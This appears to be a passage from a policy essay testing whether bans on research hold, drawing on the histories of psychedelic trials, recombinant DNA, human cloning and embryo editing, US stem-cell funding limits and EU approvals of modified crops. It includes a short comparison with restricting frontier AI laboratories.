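Scientists went on publishing about psychedelics under prohibition, and the research that disappeared was mainly testing on people. *The psychedelic afterglow phenomenon*, a systematic review of effects in the month after a dose, includes seven articles from 1958 to 1971, none from 1972 to 1998 and 45 from 1999 to August 2021. But Blossom's *Trends in the Top-Cited Articles on Classic Psychedelics*, a summary of a study covering 8,889 publications of all kinds, puts the first peak between about 1965 and 1975. Among the most-cited older articles, 70 per cent reported pharmacological outcomes, compared with 18 per cent of the recent ones.

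Some neuroscientists blame the drug laws. They point out that Schedule I is circular, because a drug is put there if it has no accepted medical use, and being there makes a medical use hard to establish. They report that in 2013 only three of several thousand British hospitals had a licence for drugs in the equivalent British class. A licence took about a year and many thousands of pounds to get, and a manufacturer wanted at least £100,000 for 100 doses of psilocybin. Researchers in Canada needed more than four years to get permission to import MDMA, another Schedule I drug, even after the health ministry had approved their trial.

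Oram argues that the government did not shut the research down. The largest drop came when Sandoz withdrew in 1966, four years before Schedule I existed, and officials then tried to keep the research going. In the 1970s the FDA said it received few applications, and it pointed to widespread research on marijuana, which was in the same schedule. In a 1972 magazine survey, however, 81 per cent of respondents called government red tape a "large" obstacle, though only readers interested in psychedelics took part.

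In an earlier article, *Efficacy and enlightenment* (2014), Oram argued that difficulties in the research itself did as much damage as the controversy over recreational use. LSD therapists believed that the drug worked by deepening psychotherapy, while the 1962 rules demanded the kind of controlled trials that suit ordinary medicines. *A Systematic Review of Reporting Practices in Psychedelic Clinical Trials* describes Oram's account of the four trials of LSD for alcoholism that the NIMH funded between 1963 and 1968. Patients in the first two received almost no psychotherapy. One trial found LSD slightly better than the comparison treatment at two months, but the difference then faded, and the other found no lasting benefit.

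*Psychedelic therapy without durable effects* reviews controlled studies from 1965 to 1977. One study compared a high dose of LSD, a low dose and conventional treatment. Both LSD groups did better immediately afterwards, but the three groups did not differ at 6, 12 or 18 months, even though the LSD patients had received about 20 per cent more hours of therapy. Defenders of LSD can cite a pooled analysis of six early trials against alcoholism, in which LSD did at least as well as any other available treatment. Funders in the 1970s did not have that analysis and saw mostly disappointing results.

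The field also lost its reputation. Harvard dismissed the psychologists Timothy Leary and Richard Alpert in 1963, after their research had turned into heavy drug-taking among colleagues and students. "If you wanted to kill your career, you did research on psychedelics", according to Popular Science's *Why Doctors Can't Give You LSD (But Maybe They Should)* (2013).

Hall (2021), in *Why was early therapeutic research on psychedelic drugs abandoned?*, concludes that several causes acted together, including the 1962 rules, weak trial results and the drug industry's lack of interest. This seems right for the collapse itself, since most of the programmes had ended before 1970. Scheduling probably mattered more afterwards, and helps to explain why almost nobody restarted the work for two decades, when each new trial meant paying for licences, secure storage and specially made drugs.

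The LSD case is a weak test of whether a ban can hold when the commercial rewards are large. Sandoz had no patent on the drug and no wish to sell it, so no company stood to lose much when the research ended. Researchers also could not easily move abroad, because Sandoz had cut off supplies everywhere and a 1971 United Nations convention committed its members to similar controls.

### The return of the trials

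Regulators began to approve trials on people again in the early 1990s. Charities such as the Multidisciplinary Association for Psychedelic Studies and the Heffter Research Institute had sustained the field, and Petranker and colleagues credit them with decades of lobbying. *The Therapeutic Potential of Psilocybin* describes trials at the University of California, Los Angeles in 2004 and at Johns Hopkins University in 2006. Private investors followed, some with profits from legal cannabis.

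Psychedelic research grew slowly at first and then very fast. *The Use of Psychedelics in the Treatment of Medical Conditions* found that 105 trials in the American registry started between 2007 and 2020, 77 per cent of them in 2017 or later. *A Molecule-Resolved Bibliometric Analysis of PubMed-Indexed Psychedelic Research (2015–2025)* (Pastuszak, Jakuszkowiak-Wojten and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 publications on psilocybin in 2015 and 194 in the first ten months of 2025. The count for LSD rose from 38 to 117.

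Psilocybin and LSD remained in Schedule I throughout and were still there in October 2026, as Johnson and Arora note in *Psychedelics Could Remain Schedule I Drugs Even if FDA Approved as Medicines*. Scheduling alone therefore cannot make research impossible, but it does make research slow and expensive, which is enough to stop it when few people want to pay for it.

On 9 November 2026 the company Compass Pathways completed its application to sell psilocybin for depression that other treatments have not relieved, as Kuntz reported in *NDA Submission Complete* (2026). More than 1,000 people took part in its three main trials. In one of the two large final trials, 39 per cent of the patients given two doses had a clinically meaningful improvement by the sixth week.

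By now the government supported the research. In April 2026 the president ordered health officials to speed up access to treatments for serious mental illness, and in September FDA staff described steps to bring psychedelic therapies to patients sooner (Angell, 2026, *FDA Officials Lay Out Plan To Make Psychedelic Therapies Available To Patients*). Compass had received a voucher for a review of one or two months. A few days after it applied for approval, however, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the voucher programme, which would mean a review of 10 to 12 months. The health department replied that the programme was continuing. Even after approval, Compass could not sell the drug until federal and state authorities had moved it out of Schedule I (Psychiatric Times, *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*).

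It is still uncertain how much Compass can earn from psilocybin. Its share price fell by more than 35 per cent on reports that a non-profit, the Usona Institute, had also applied to sell the drug, according to BioSpace's *Compass to submit psilocybin depression drug for approval imminently after stock wobbles* (2026). Nobody can keep rivals from using the molecule itself, so Compass relies on its own formulation. Parrish (2026), in *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*, adds that prices, insurance coverage and patients' access could decide which seller wins.

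The law could still give an approved seller some protection. In *Beware the Bifurcated Schedule for Psychedelics*, Johnson and Arora warn that regulators might reschedule only the approved product and leave psilocybin itself in Schedule I. The approved company could then sell its capsules while mushrooms containing the same substance remained illegal. Regulators did this in 1986 with Marinol, a medicine that contains the main active ingredient of cannabis. Stigler would have expected an industry to welcome such a rule.

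### Sellers, researchers and AI laboratories

Under the laws of 1965 and 1970, dealers kept selling psychedelics while researchers stopped studying them, mainly because researchers needed more from other people. A dealer needs a supply and buyers, who can judge the drugs by taking them. A clinical researcher needs a licence to hold the drug, a hospital or university to work in, a grant, and a journal to publish the results, and the project ends if any of these is refused. Researchers can hardly work in secret instead, because regulators and other doctors will not rely on a trial they cannot examine.

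Abramson still had LSD from Sandoz and told the FDA's inspector that the government had no right to decide which drugs a doctor gave his patients. Yet he said he had not used it on anyone since the new rules, because he feared malpractice suits. The inspector believed him and thought he was unlikely to risk his standing as a doctor and a future sponsor.

A laboratory that trains frontier models is in much the same position as the psychiatrists. It depends on investors, on engineers who want to keep their careers and, despite some smuggling, on a few large chip suppliers. If those suppliers cut it off, as Sandoz cut off the psychiatrists, its next training run would be at risk whatever its owners wanted. Someone who works on algorithms at home is more like the dealer, since a company might buy the result without asking where it came from.

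AI research differs from clinical research in several ways, most of which suggest that law would find it harder to stop. An AI laboratory does not need to publish, because customers can learn what a model does by using it, and the laboratory can use the model itself. Trained parameters can be copied and, like drugs, sold in secret. A government that wanted the research for military reasons could itself provide the licence, the building and the money.

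The incentives differ even more. Most LSD researchers lived on grants and depended on a company that had lost interest in the drug, while AI firms expect to keep large profits and can pay for lobbyists. LSD also disappointed the people who paid for the trials, which made the research easy to abandon. A ban on frontier training would stop work that was succeeding, and every improvement in the models before the ban would give investors more reason to fight it.

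## Recombinant DNA and human cloning: genetic research with and without an industry behind it

Genetics is a better test than LSD of whether a restriction can hold against an industry. From 1974, scientists and governments restricted recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms, and a large industry soon grew out of that research. They later restricted human reproductive cloning and the editing of genes that children inherit, and few investors took an interest in either until 2025.

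### A halt without a law

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that recognise a particular DNA sequence. One of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, which join readily to any other DNA the same enzyme has cut. A researcher can therefore splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into bacteria, which copy the gene whenever they divide. If the gene is for a human hormone, the bacteria may produce the hormone.

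Recombinant DNA research might give bacteria dangerous genes. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to splice bacterial genes into a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He also planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed that step after a colleague objected.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the voluntary halt to some recombinant DNA experiments from records and interviews. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of the research, during the later dispute over the rules for it. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from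 animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. No law required anyone to comply, but the halt lasted until February 1975, when about 150 biologists from 13 countries, only a handful of whom worked for companies, met at Asilomar in California.

On the third evening lawyers told the participants how courts might hold them liable for accidents, which strengthened their wish to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight. By noon the next day all but four or five participants had accepted it, and most experiments could resume under safeguards that depended on the estimated risk. The safeguards were both physical, such as specially equipped laboratories, and biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. James Watson, who had helped launch the halt, voted against the statement because he now wanted the work to resume without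 such detailed restrictions.

An NIH advisory committee adopted the statement the following day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories, and full guidelines followed in July 1976. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA techniques without permission on two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy. Treating them abroad did not protect him, because the NIH still controlled his existing grants and his chances of new ones. But the guidelines did not bind companies using their own money.

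### Cambridge and Congress

Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is located, went further. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 article in the Harvard student newspaper, reports that Mayor Alfred Vellucci campaigned for a complete ban. In the summer of 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months. Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes a narrower halt, in which Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology agreed at the council's request to suspend only experiments that needed the second-highest level of containment. A board of citizens studied the question and recommended that the work resume under the NIH guidelines. The council agreed in February 1977 but set slightly stricter standards.

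Harvard researchers complained that, during the halt, scientists in California had made a discovery that the Harvard researchers could have pursued. One of the Harvard researchers, Thomas Maniatis, moved his work to a more secure laboratory in New York State, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The halt delayed individual scientists, but other cities allowed the same experiments, so it could not delay the field by much.

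Congress considered making safety rules binding on all researchers. Zimmerman explained to a subcommittee in *The Recombinant DNA Act* that one House bill would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to private research for two years. Senator Edward Kennedy's tougher bill would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, with inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

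The most conspicuous lobbyists came from universities. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* reported that the chairman of the House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill, and that a congressional aide called a later version "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form". After its experience in Cambridge, Harvard mainly wanted a federal law that would override stricter local rules, while Kennedy wanted cities to remain free to set them.

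No bill became law. Kennedy put off action in September 1977, and Xconomy attributes the failure partly to animosity between the chairmen of the House committee and its subcommittee. Drug companies were also active. *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (Wright, 2016) cites government records of a meeting between the NIH and private industry in June 1976, and of later meetings between health officials and the drug manufacturers' association. The sceptic can fairly say that the legislation was blocked, although universities did much of the blocking and the chairmen's feud helped.

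### The arrival of the industry

Herbert Boyer, a co-inventor of the technique, and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in California in April 1976, three months before the NIH published its guidelines. Within two and a half years, the company and its academic partners had made bacteria produce human insulin. Diabetics already bought large amounts of insulin from pigs and cattle, so Genentech could count on demand for its product. Park and Thacher (1977) wrote in *Dealing With Experts* that molecular biologists were already briefing Wall Street.

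It was less clear whether a company could keep rivals from copying its bacteria. Ananda Chakrabarty, a General Electric scientist who had been at Asilomar, had developed a bacterium that could break down crude oil, but the patent office refused to let him patent it because it was alive. In June 1980, in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that people could patent living organisms they had invented. Chakrabarty had not used gene splicing, but the ruling applied equally to spliced organisms and so increased what companies could earn across the whole field. When Genentech first sold shares to the public that October, their price more than doubled within an hour.

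A second change in 1980, the Bayh-Dole Act, made it easier for universities to own and license patents on government-funded research. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters reports that drug companies' research spending rose from $1.5 billion in 1980 to $22.4 billion in 2000.

### Why the NIH relaxed its rules

The NIH first substantially relaxed the Asilomar rules at the end of 1978. Wright argues that national governments, companies, scientists and sections of the public settled the issue by pressing their interests, without anyone having resolved the technical problems. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said at the time that the NIH was weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever". Environmentalists suspected that the NIH wanted looser rules in place before Congress could write the existing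 ones into law. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals predated the bill then before Congress.

Some new evidence emerged in 1977, when specialists at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, judged that there was no serious risk of the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* becoming a dangerous gut germ. Some of the underlying facts had been available at Asilomar, but the participants had too little time to think them through. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had been among the first to call for caution, thought the NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly. But King was right that the agency had no programme to measure exactly how dangerous the experiments were, and a few years without accidents could not rule out a rare disaster.

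The timing suggests that commercial pressure played only a secondary part in the first relaxation of the guidelines. In 1978 companies were still free to ignore them, so they had less to gain from changing the guidelines than from keeping them out of federal law. The scientists who had to follow the guidelines wanted to get on with their experiments and keep up with competitors. But their motives were not purely academic. The Harvard biologist George Wald complained that some pioneers of the technique sat on the boards of companies that hoped to use it.

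Commerce probably mattered more from 1980 on. By then companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily submitting their plans to the NIH committee, which wrote safety standards for large-scale production. Fredrickson was pleased that the committee had helped prevent delays between laboratory and factory. The rules loosened quickly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 the NIH had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, which is consistent with their responding to the same evidence or competing for the same industry. The evidence therefore better explains why the rules began to loosen, while competition helps explain why they loosened so fast and why Congress never applied them to companies.

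Walters, who served on the committee for three terms, estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines set the research back by two or three years at most. He admired the system and had reason to understate the delay, but nothing suggests it was much longer. Some work also left the country. Biogen, which scientists and investors founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva.

### Bans on cloning

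To clone a mammal, scientists remove the nucleus of an egg, replace it with the nucleus of a body cell, and start a pregnancy with the resulting embryo. In 1997, Scottish researchers announced the first clone of an adult mammal, Dolly the sheep, the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a human baby. Clonaid, a company with ties to a religious sect, claimed in December 2002 that it had done so but never produced any proof.

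Many countries banned reproductive cloning before anyone could do it. A 2001 British law allows up to ten years in prison for placing a cloned embryo in a woman, and a 2004 French law allows up to thirty. Some American states ban reproductive cloning, but the federal government does not. The House of Representatives passed bans in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither, because opponents of reproductive cloning could not agree whether to let scientists clone embryos for stem-cell research.

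The same dispute spoiled an attempt at a treaty. In 2001 France and Germany proposed that the United Nations draft a convention against reproductive cloning, which nearly all governments agreed should be banned. The United States and others insisted that it also cover cloning for research. In March 2005 the General Assembly settled for a declaration that calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The declaration passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and is not binding. The cloning industry, which barely existed, played no part in this failure. The treaty failed because governments that agreed on banning reproductive cloning tied that ban to a more divisive one.

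### He Jiankui and the American rider

Gene editing lets scientists change an embryo's DNA without cloning a person. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. A year later China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

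The restraint had therefore failed at least once, in a country that forbade the experiment. He Jiankui kept the pregnancy secret but wanted credit for the births, and the announcement led to his conviction. A private clinic that wanted only its patients' money would have less reason to announce anything, and no one could tell by looking that a child had been edited.

In the United States the main barrier is a rider of roughly 100 words that Congress attaches to the annual spending bill. It forbids the FDA to consider any clinical trial with embryos that carry a heritable genetic modification. Since nobody may begin such a trial without applying to the FDA, the rider effectively outlaws pregnancies with these embryos but not laboratory research on them. A second provision denies federal money to research on embryos, but scientists with private money may edit them, according to a Bloomberg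 report republished by Jewish World Review.

Congress kept the rider after He's announcement, although annual riders seem easy to remove because opponents need only persuade Congress to leave them out once. *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Darnovsky, 2019) reported that this one was at risk of removal only months after the announcement. The House bill for 2027 also contains it (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). The House passed that bill by 213 votes to 210 in June 2026 and sent it to the Senate (LegiScan, *US HB8646*, 2026). The narrow margin reveals little about support for the rider, because the bill also funds the FDA and much of the Department of Agriculture.

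### What an edited baby would be worth

The medical market is small because parents usually have an alternative. If one parent has one copy of a faulty gene, and one copy is enough to cause the disease, each embryo has a one in two chance of not inheriting the gene. Doctors can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them, and implant a healthy one. With four embryos, the chance that all have the faulty gene is one in sixteen.

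Couples who would pass a genetic disease to every embryo can have a healthy child who is genetically their own only through embryo editing. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) describes a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders that put the number of births to such couples in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. Thousands of such couples may live in sub-Saharan Africa, where sickle cell disease is common, but few could pay a high price.

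The table compares this market with two larger ones. The prices are invented, and the total of 96,000 American IVF births is for 2023.

| Customers in the United States | Births a year | Price | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples who would pass a disease to every embryo | 12 | $2 million | $24 million |
| One in ten IVF births | 9,600 | $20,000 | $192 million |
| All IVF births | 96,000 | $20,000 | $1.9 billion |

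To reach the second or third row, a company would have to sell editing to parents who could have a healthy child without it. The biologist and entrepreneur Max Berry told a conference in Berkeley in 2025 that parents would want taller or cleverer children, and that curing disease offered hardly any benefit. But many genes influence intelligence, each with a small effect, and experts doubt that editing could change it much.

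Even the medical use of embryo editing is not ready. Editing may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. A laboratory can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it may implant an embryo with faults in the cells it didn't test. The child would live with any mistake and could pass it on, and a company would risk lawsuits for decades.

A successful company might also struggle to keep the profits. The Broad Institute of MIT and Harvard, which controls licences for the most precise editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for inherited changes. Much of the biotechnology industry also wants the restraint to continue. In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy, one of which represents companies, called for a ten-year worldwide ban on such changes. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR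 babies* welcomed the call. The organisations' members treat patients with edits that children do not inherit, and a scandal over damaged babies could hurt that business, which is much larger.

### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Investors still funded embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Business Standard (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was considering work in the United Arab Emirates and said it would not begin human trials until it had established that editing was safe. Another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, planned trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, where it might avoid American rules, according to an excerpt on the Genetic Literacy Project website. Berry told the Berkeley conference that a well-funded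 group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three gene-therapy organisations thought the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

Bootstrap Bio shut down in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics, in New York, closed in March 2026. The companies blamed money problems and internal conflict, according to a report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Neither named the law as a cause, although a company barred from selling its product in its own country will find it harder to raise money.

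Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started a successor, Origin Genomics, the same month. In its launch statement, the company promised to operate only in the United States, obey federal and state rules, and confine itself to research. By September 2026 it was testing editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Tie hopes to produce enough data to persuade Congress to lift the rider.

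The restraint has so far survived commercial investment, but that investment has been small. OpenAI's financing round of March 2025 was more than a thousand times what Preventive raised. The comparison with recombinant DNA is also imperfect, because the two restrictions differed in more than their commercial stakes. Recombinant bacteria turned out to be less dangerous than biologists had feared, and they raised fewer moral objections than altering a child. If embryo editing became safe and companies began raising billions for it, the rider would come under much greater pressure.

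Relocation is the more immediate risk. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law and bioethics, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism", in which parents would travel to countries with weaker rules. A fertility clinic needs far less equipment than training a frontier model does, and parents can bring the resulting child home.

Under the rider, companies can also still do most of the work that would make its repeal more likely. Two of Origin's investors, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, gave it three embryos with a mutation that has caused cancer in Nicole's family for generations. IVF had produced one embryo without the mutation, but the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. If Origin can show that its method is safe, it can bring Congress both the missing evidence and parents like the Ezras, who have a stronger claim on legislators' sympathy than people with only a financial stake.

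## Stem cells in the United States and modified crops in Europe: restrictions in one jurisdiction

The sceptic's sixth premise is that research restricted in one country will continue in another. Two restrictions from around 2000 give a rough measure of how much research moves abroad. In 2001 the United States limited federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, and from 1998 the European Union (EU) almost stopped approving genetically modified crops. In both cases, other rich countries continued the same research.

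### A limit on money

Embryonic stem cells can turn into almost any type of cell in the body, so researchers hope to use them to replace cells that patients have lost to diabetes or Parkinson's disease. James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Researchers start a stem-cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory, by taking cells from an embryo about a week old, which destroys the embryo.

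On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) said there were more than 60, but five years later researchers with federal grants could obtain only 21. Most of the old lines also contained traces of the mouse cells on which laboratories had grown them, which made them poorly suited for use in treatments.

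The decision made no experiment illegal. Companies, charities and states could still pay for new lines, and a 2006 White House fact sheet, preserved by The American Presidency Project, stated that "There Is No Ban On Embryonic Stem Cell Research". It added that Bush was the first president to fund the research. But scientists saw the decision as a setback because they had expected more after the Clinton administration invited grant applications in 2000.

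The limit also affected work the government did not pay for. Scientists who had federal grants for the approved lines had to keep any work on new lines in a separate laboratory, with its own equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego, who studied how stem cells become brain cells, said that the fundraising and duplication took resources away from other things. "I'm limiting my effort in this field", he said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*.

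### How far American research fell

Science was growing faster outside the United States anyway, so a fall in the American share of stem cell research would not prove that the policy caused it. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) therefore compares stem cells with RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. American researchers had also pioneered RNA interference in 1998, biologists thought it about as important as stem cells, and no government restricted it. Few laboratories could easily switch from one field to the other.

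The study counted yearly citations to 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference, treating each citation as a sign that someone was building on the work. It then compared American with foreign authors in each field.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the policy Americans and foreigners each wrote 100 follow-up papers a year on RNA interference and 100 on stem cells. A few years later, foreigners write 200 a year in each field, while Americans write 150 on RNA interference and 90 on stem cells. Without the policy, Americans would probably have kept the same ratio to foreigners in both fields, and so would have written 150 papers on stem cells too. They wrote 90, a shortfall of 40 per cent.

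The real shortfall was 51 per cent in 2001, 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Other institutions recovered only in part, but the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. American scientists also worked with colleagues abroad, who faced fewer restrictions and sometimes had easier access to new lines. Papers with both American and foreign authors fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards.

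The figure for 2001 casts doubt on the idea that the policy caused the fall. Bush announced the limit in August, and a project typically takes six months to a year to reach publication, so hardly any of that year's papers can reflect it. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists held back after the 2000 election, when nobody knew what the new president would allow. That is possible, but even the election probably came too late to affect papers published in early 2001, so some of the fall may have had another cause.

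Other researchers have counted differently and found much less damage. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, counted only original experiments that used the cells. The American share was 41.2 per cent from 2002 to 2006 and 41.6 per cent over the next five years. In 2003, the worst year in Furman and colleagues' estimates, it was 45 per cent. Löser and colleagues also object to comparing stem cells with RNA interference, because any competent molecular biologist can use RNA interference, whereas stem cells are scarce and hard to keep alive. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, made the same comparison but counted publications instead of citations. Americans had contributed to 34 per cent of the papers in each field by 2010.

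The studies partly measure different things. Many papers that cite the early discoveries report no experiment with the cells, and a ten-year total can obscure a weak first few years, when there were few papers. Vakili and colleagues themselves mention a brief lag. American research most likely fell behind for two or three years and then caught up, though estimates of the gap depend heavily on the method.

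The American share of papers fell furthest in the creation of new stem-cell lines, for which the government had refused all funding. Moon and Cho (2014) report in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell* that it dropped from 25 per cent in 1998–2001 to 13.9 per cent in 2002–2005, while the American share of all embryonic stem-cell papers rose. These percentages appear to represent two papers out of eight in the first period and five out of 36 in the second, so the fall itself means little. The gap within the second period is more telling, because Americans wrote nearly 30 per cent of all embryonic stem-cell papers but less than half that share of the papers on new lines.

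### California, and the rest of the world

Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led a campaign to replace the federal money in California. In November 2004, 59 per cent of the state's voters approved Proposition 71, which gave $3 billion to a new agency for stem-cell research, or $300 million a year if spread over ten years. By comparison, the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, although the Californian agency could also fund other stem-cell research.

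State money came too late to start the American recovery, which was under way in 2004. New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005. Private donors must have mattered more at first, while state money helped sustain the growth and influenced where it happened. Vakili and colleagues found that publications rose steeply after about 2007 in the states that had begun funding early and declined in those that never did. California alone produced 30 per cent of the American papers.

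*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an opinion article in The Scientist, argued that the federal limit had increased funding worldwide by provoking states, companies and donors to act. That is plausible for California, where the limit gave Klein's campaign its main argument. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009, but the agency continued, and in 2020 voters approved another $5.5 billion for it, with 51 per cent in favour (Zimmer, in *Voters in California Extend Life of Stem Cell Funding Agency*).

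The world lost much less of this research than the United States did. If Americans would have produced two-fifths of the world's research, a 40 per cent shortfall in their output would have reduced the world total by 16 per cent, provided nobody abroad made up for it. Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant change in world output relative to research on RNA interference. With so few early papers to follow, they could have missed a small loss, but probably not a large one. Löser and colleagues counted 31 experimental papers worldwide in 2003 and about 430 in 2011. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them a chance to make a name in the field.

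Countries that restricted the research itself fared worse than the United States. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as constrained, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan. Most of the ten had made at least some of the work illegal. Between 1999 and 2010, they together contributed to 11 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28 per cent of papers on other stem cells. The classification needed some judgement, and public opinion may have deterred scientists as much as the law did. But a gap of that size after more than a decade suggests that legal restrictions can keep a country's research well below its normal level, even when its scientists are free to collaborate abroad.

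Companies had little at stake in American stem-cell research, because few had invested heavily and a treatment was many years away. One exception was Geron, the Californian firm that had financed Thomson's discovery. The field's recovery therefore depended more on the determination of scientists, patients and donors than on profit. In Europe, by contrast, a large industry backed modified crops from the beginning.

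### Europe stops approving modified crops

In 1996 Monsanto, an American company, began selling soya that survived Monsanto's weedkiller, and maize that made its own insecticide soon followed. The companies could keep much of the gain because they held patents on the new genes and farmers had to promise not to save seed for the next year.

The EU must approve a modified crop before anyone may plant or sell it there, and national governments vote on each approval. Approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. No law ordered the halt, and applications remained pending. The EU passed the rules in 2003 and approved a maize for import in May 2004, but it approved only one new crop for planting in the next eight years, a potato called Amflora that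 the German company BASF had developed to make starch for paper and glue. BASF waited more than 13 years for that approval.

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's halt in approving modified crops. Three years later, a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that six EU countries had banned approved crops without a proper assessment of the risks. The ruling concerned procedure. It did not decide whether the crops were safe, it left the EU free to require approval, and it could not oblige a majority of European ministers to vote for a crop. Approvals had formally resumed by then, so Europe had little to change. Canada and Argentina later settled, and European farmers still planted hardly any modified crops.

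In 2015 the EU allowed each country to ban the planting of an approved genetically modified crop for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. By that October, seventeen countries had opted out for their whole territory, and several regions had also opted out. Germany made an exception for research. The opt-outs did not cover imports, and European farmers continued to feed their animals about 30 million tonnes of imported soya and soya meal a year, most of it modified.

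None of these measures banned research, but applications to hold field trials fell by about three-quarters within four years of the halt, while American authorities continued to approve around a thousand a year. A company has little reason to test a crop outdoors where it cannot sell the seed. Trials also attracted saboteurs, because the authorities published their locations. The entomologist Alan Dewar complained in Chemistry World's *German chemical giant moves its transgenic plant operations from Europe* that judges gave light sentences to protesters the police had caught destroying trials.

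### Why the seed companies lost

On Olson's theory the seed companies should have won, since a handful of firms each stood to gain a great deal while hundreds of millions of shoppers each had a small worry. They lost partly because of the approval procedure. In most of the cases so far, an industry was trying to stop a new law and could use every committee and every vote to do so. In Europe the industry needed governments to approve its crops, so obstruction helped its opponents instead. Five governments with enough votes between them could hold up the whole industry without passing a law.

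Consumers did not need to organise either. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. Modified soya arrived from America a few months later, mixed with the ordinary kind. It saved farmers some work but offered shoppers nothing, so shoppers had no reason to accept even a tiny risk. A lower price could win them over. From 1996 two British supermarket chains stocked a cheap, clearly labelled paste made from modified tomatoes, and at first it sold very well.

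Supermarkets turned this vague unease into commercial pressure. A chain could switch soya suppliers at little cost, but it could lose many customers to a rival that advertised itself as free of modified food. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, removed modified ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and nearly all its large competitors did the same within about a year. Supermarkets also stopped selling the tomato paste. Retailers are as concentrated and as rich as seed companies, and they had nothing to gain from defending another company's patent.

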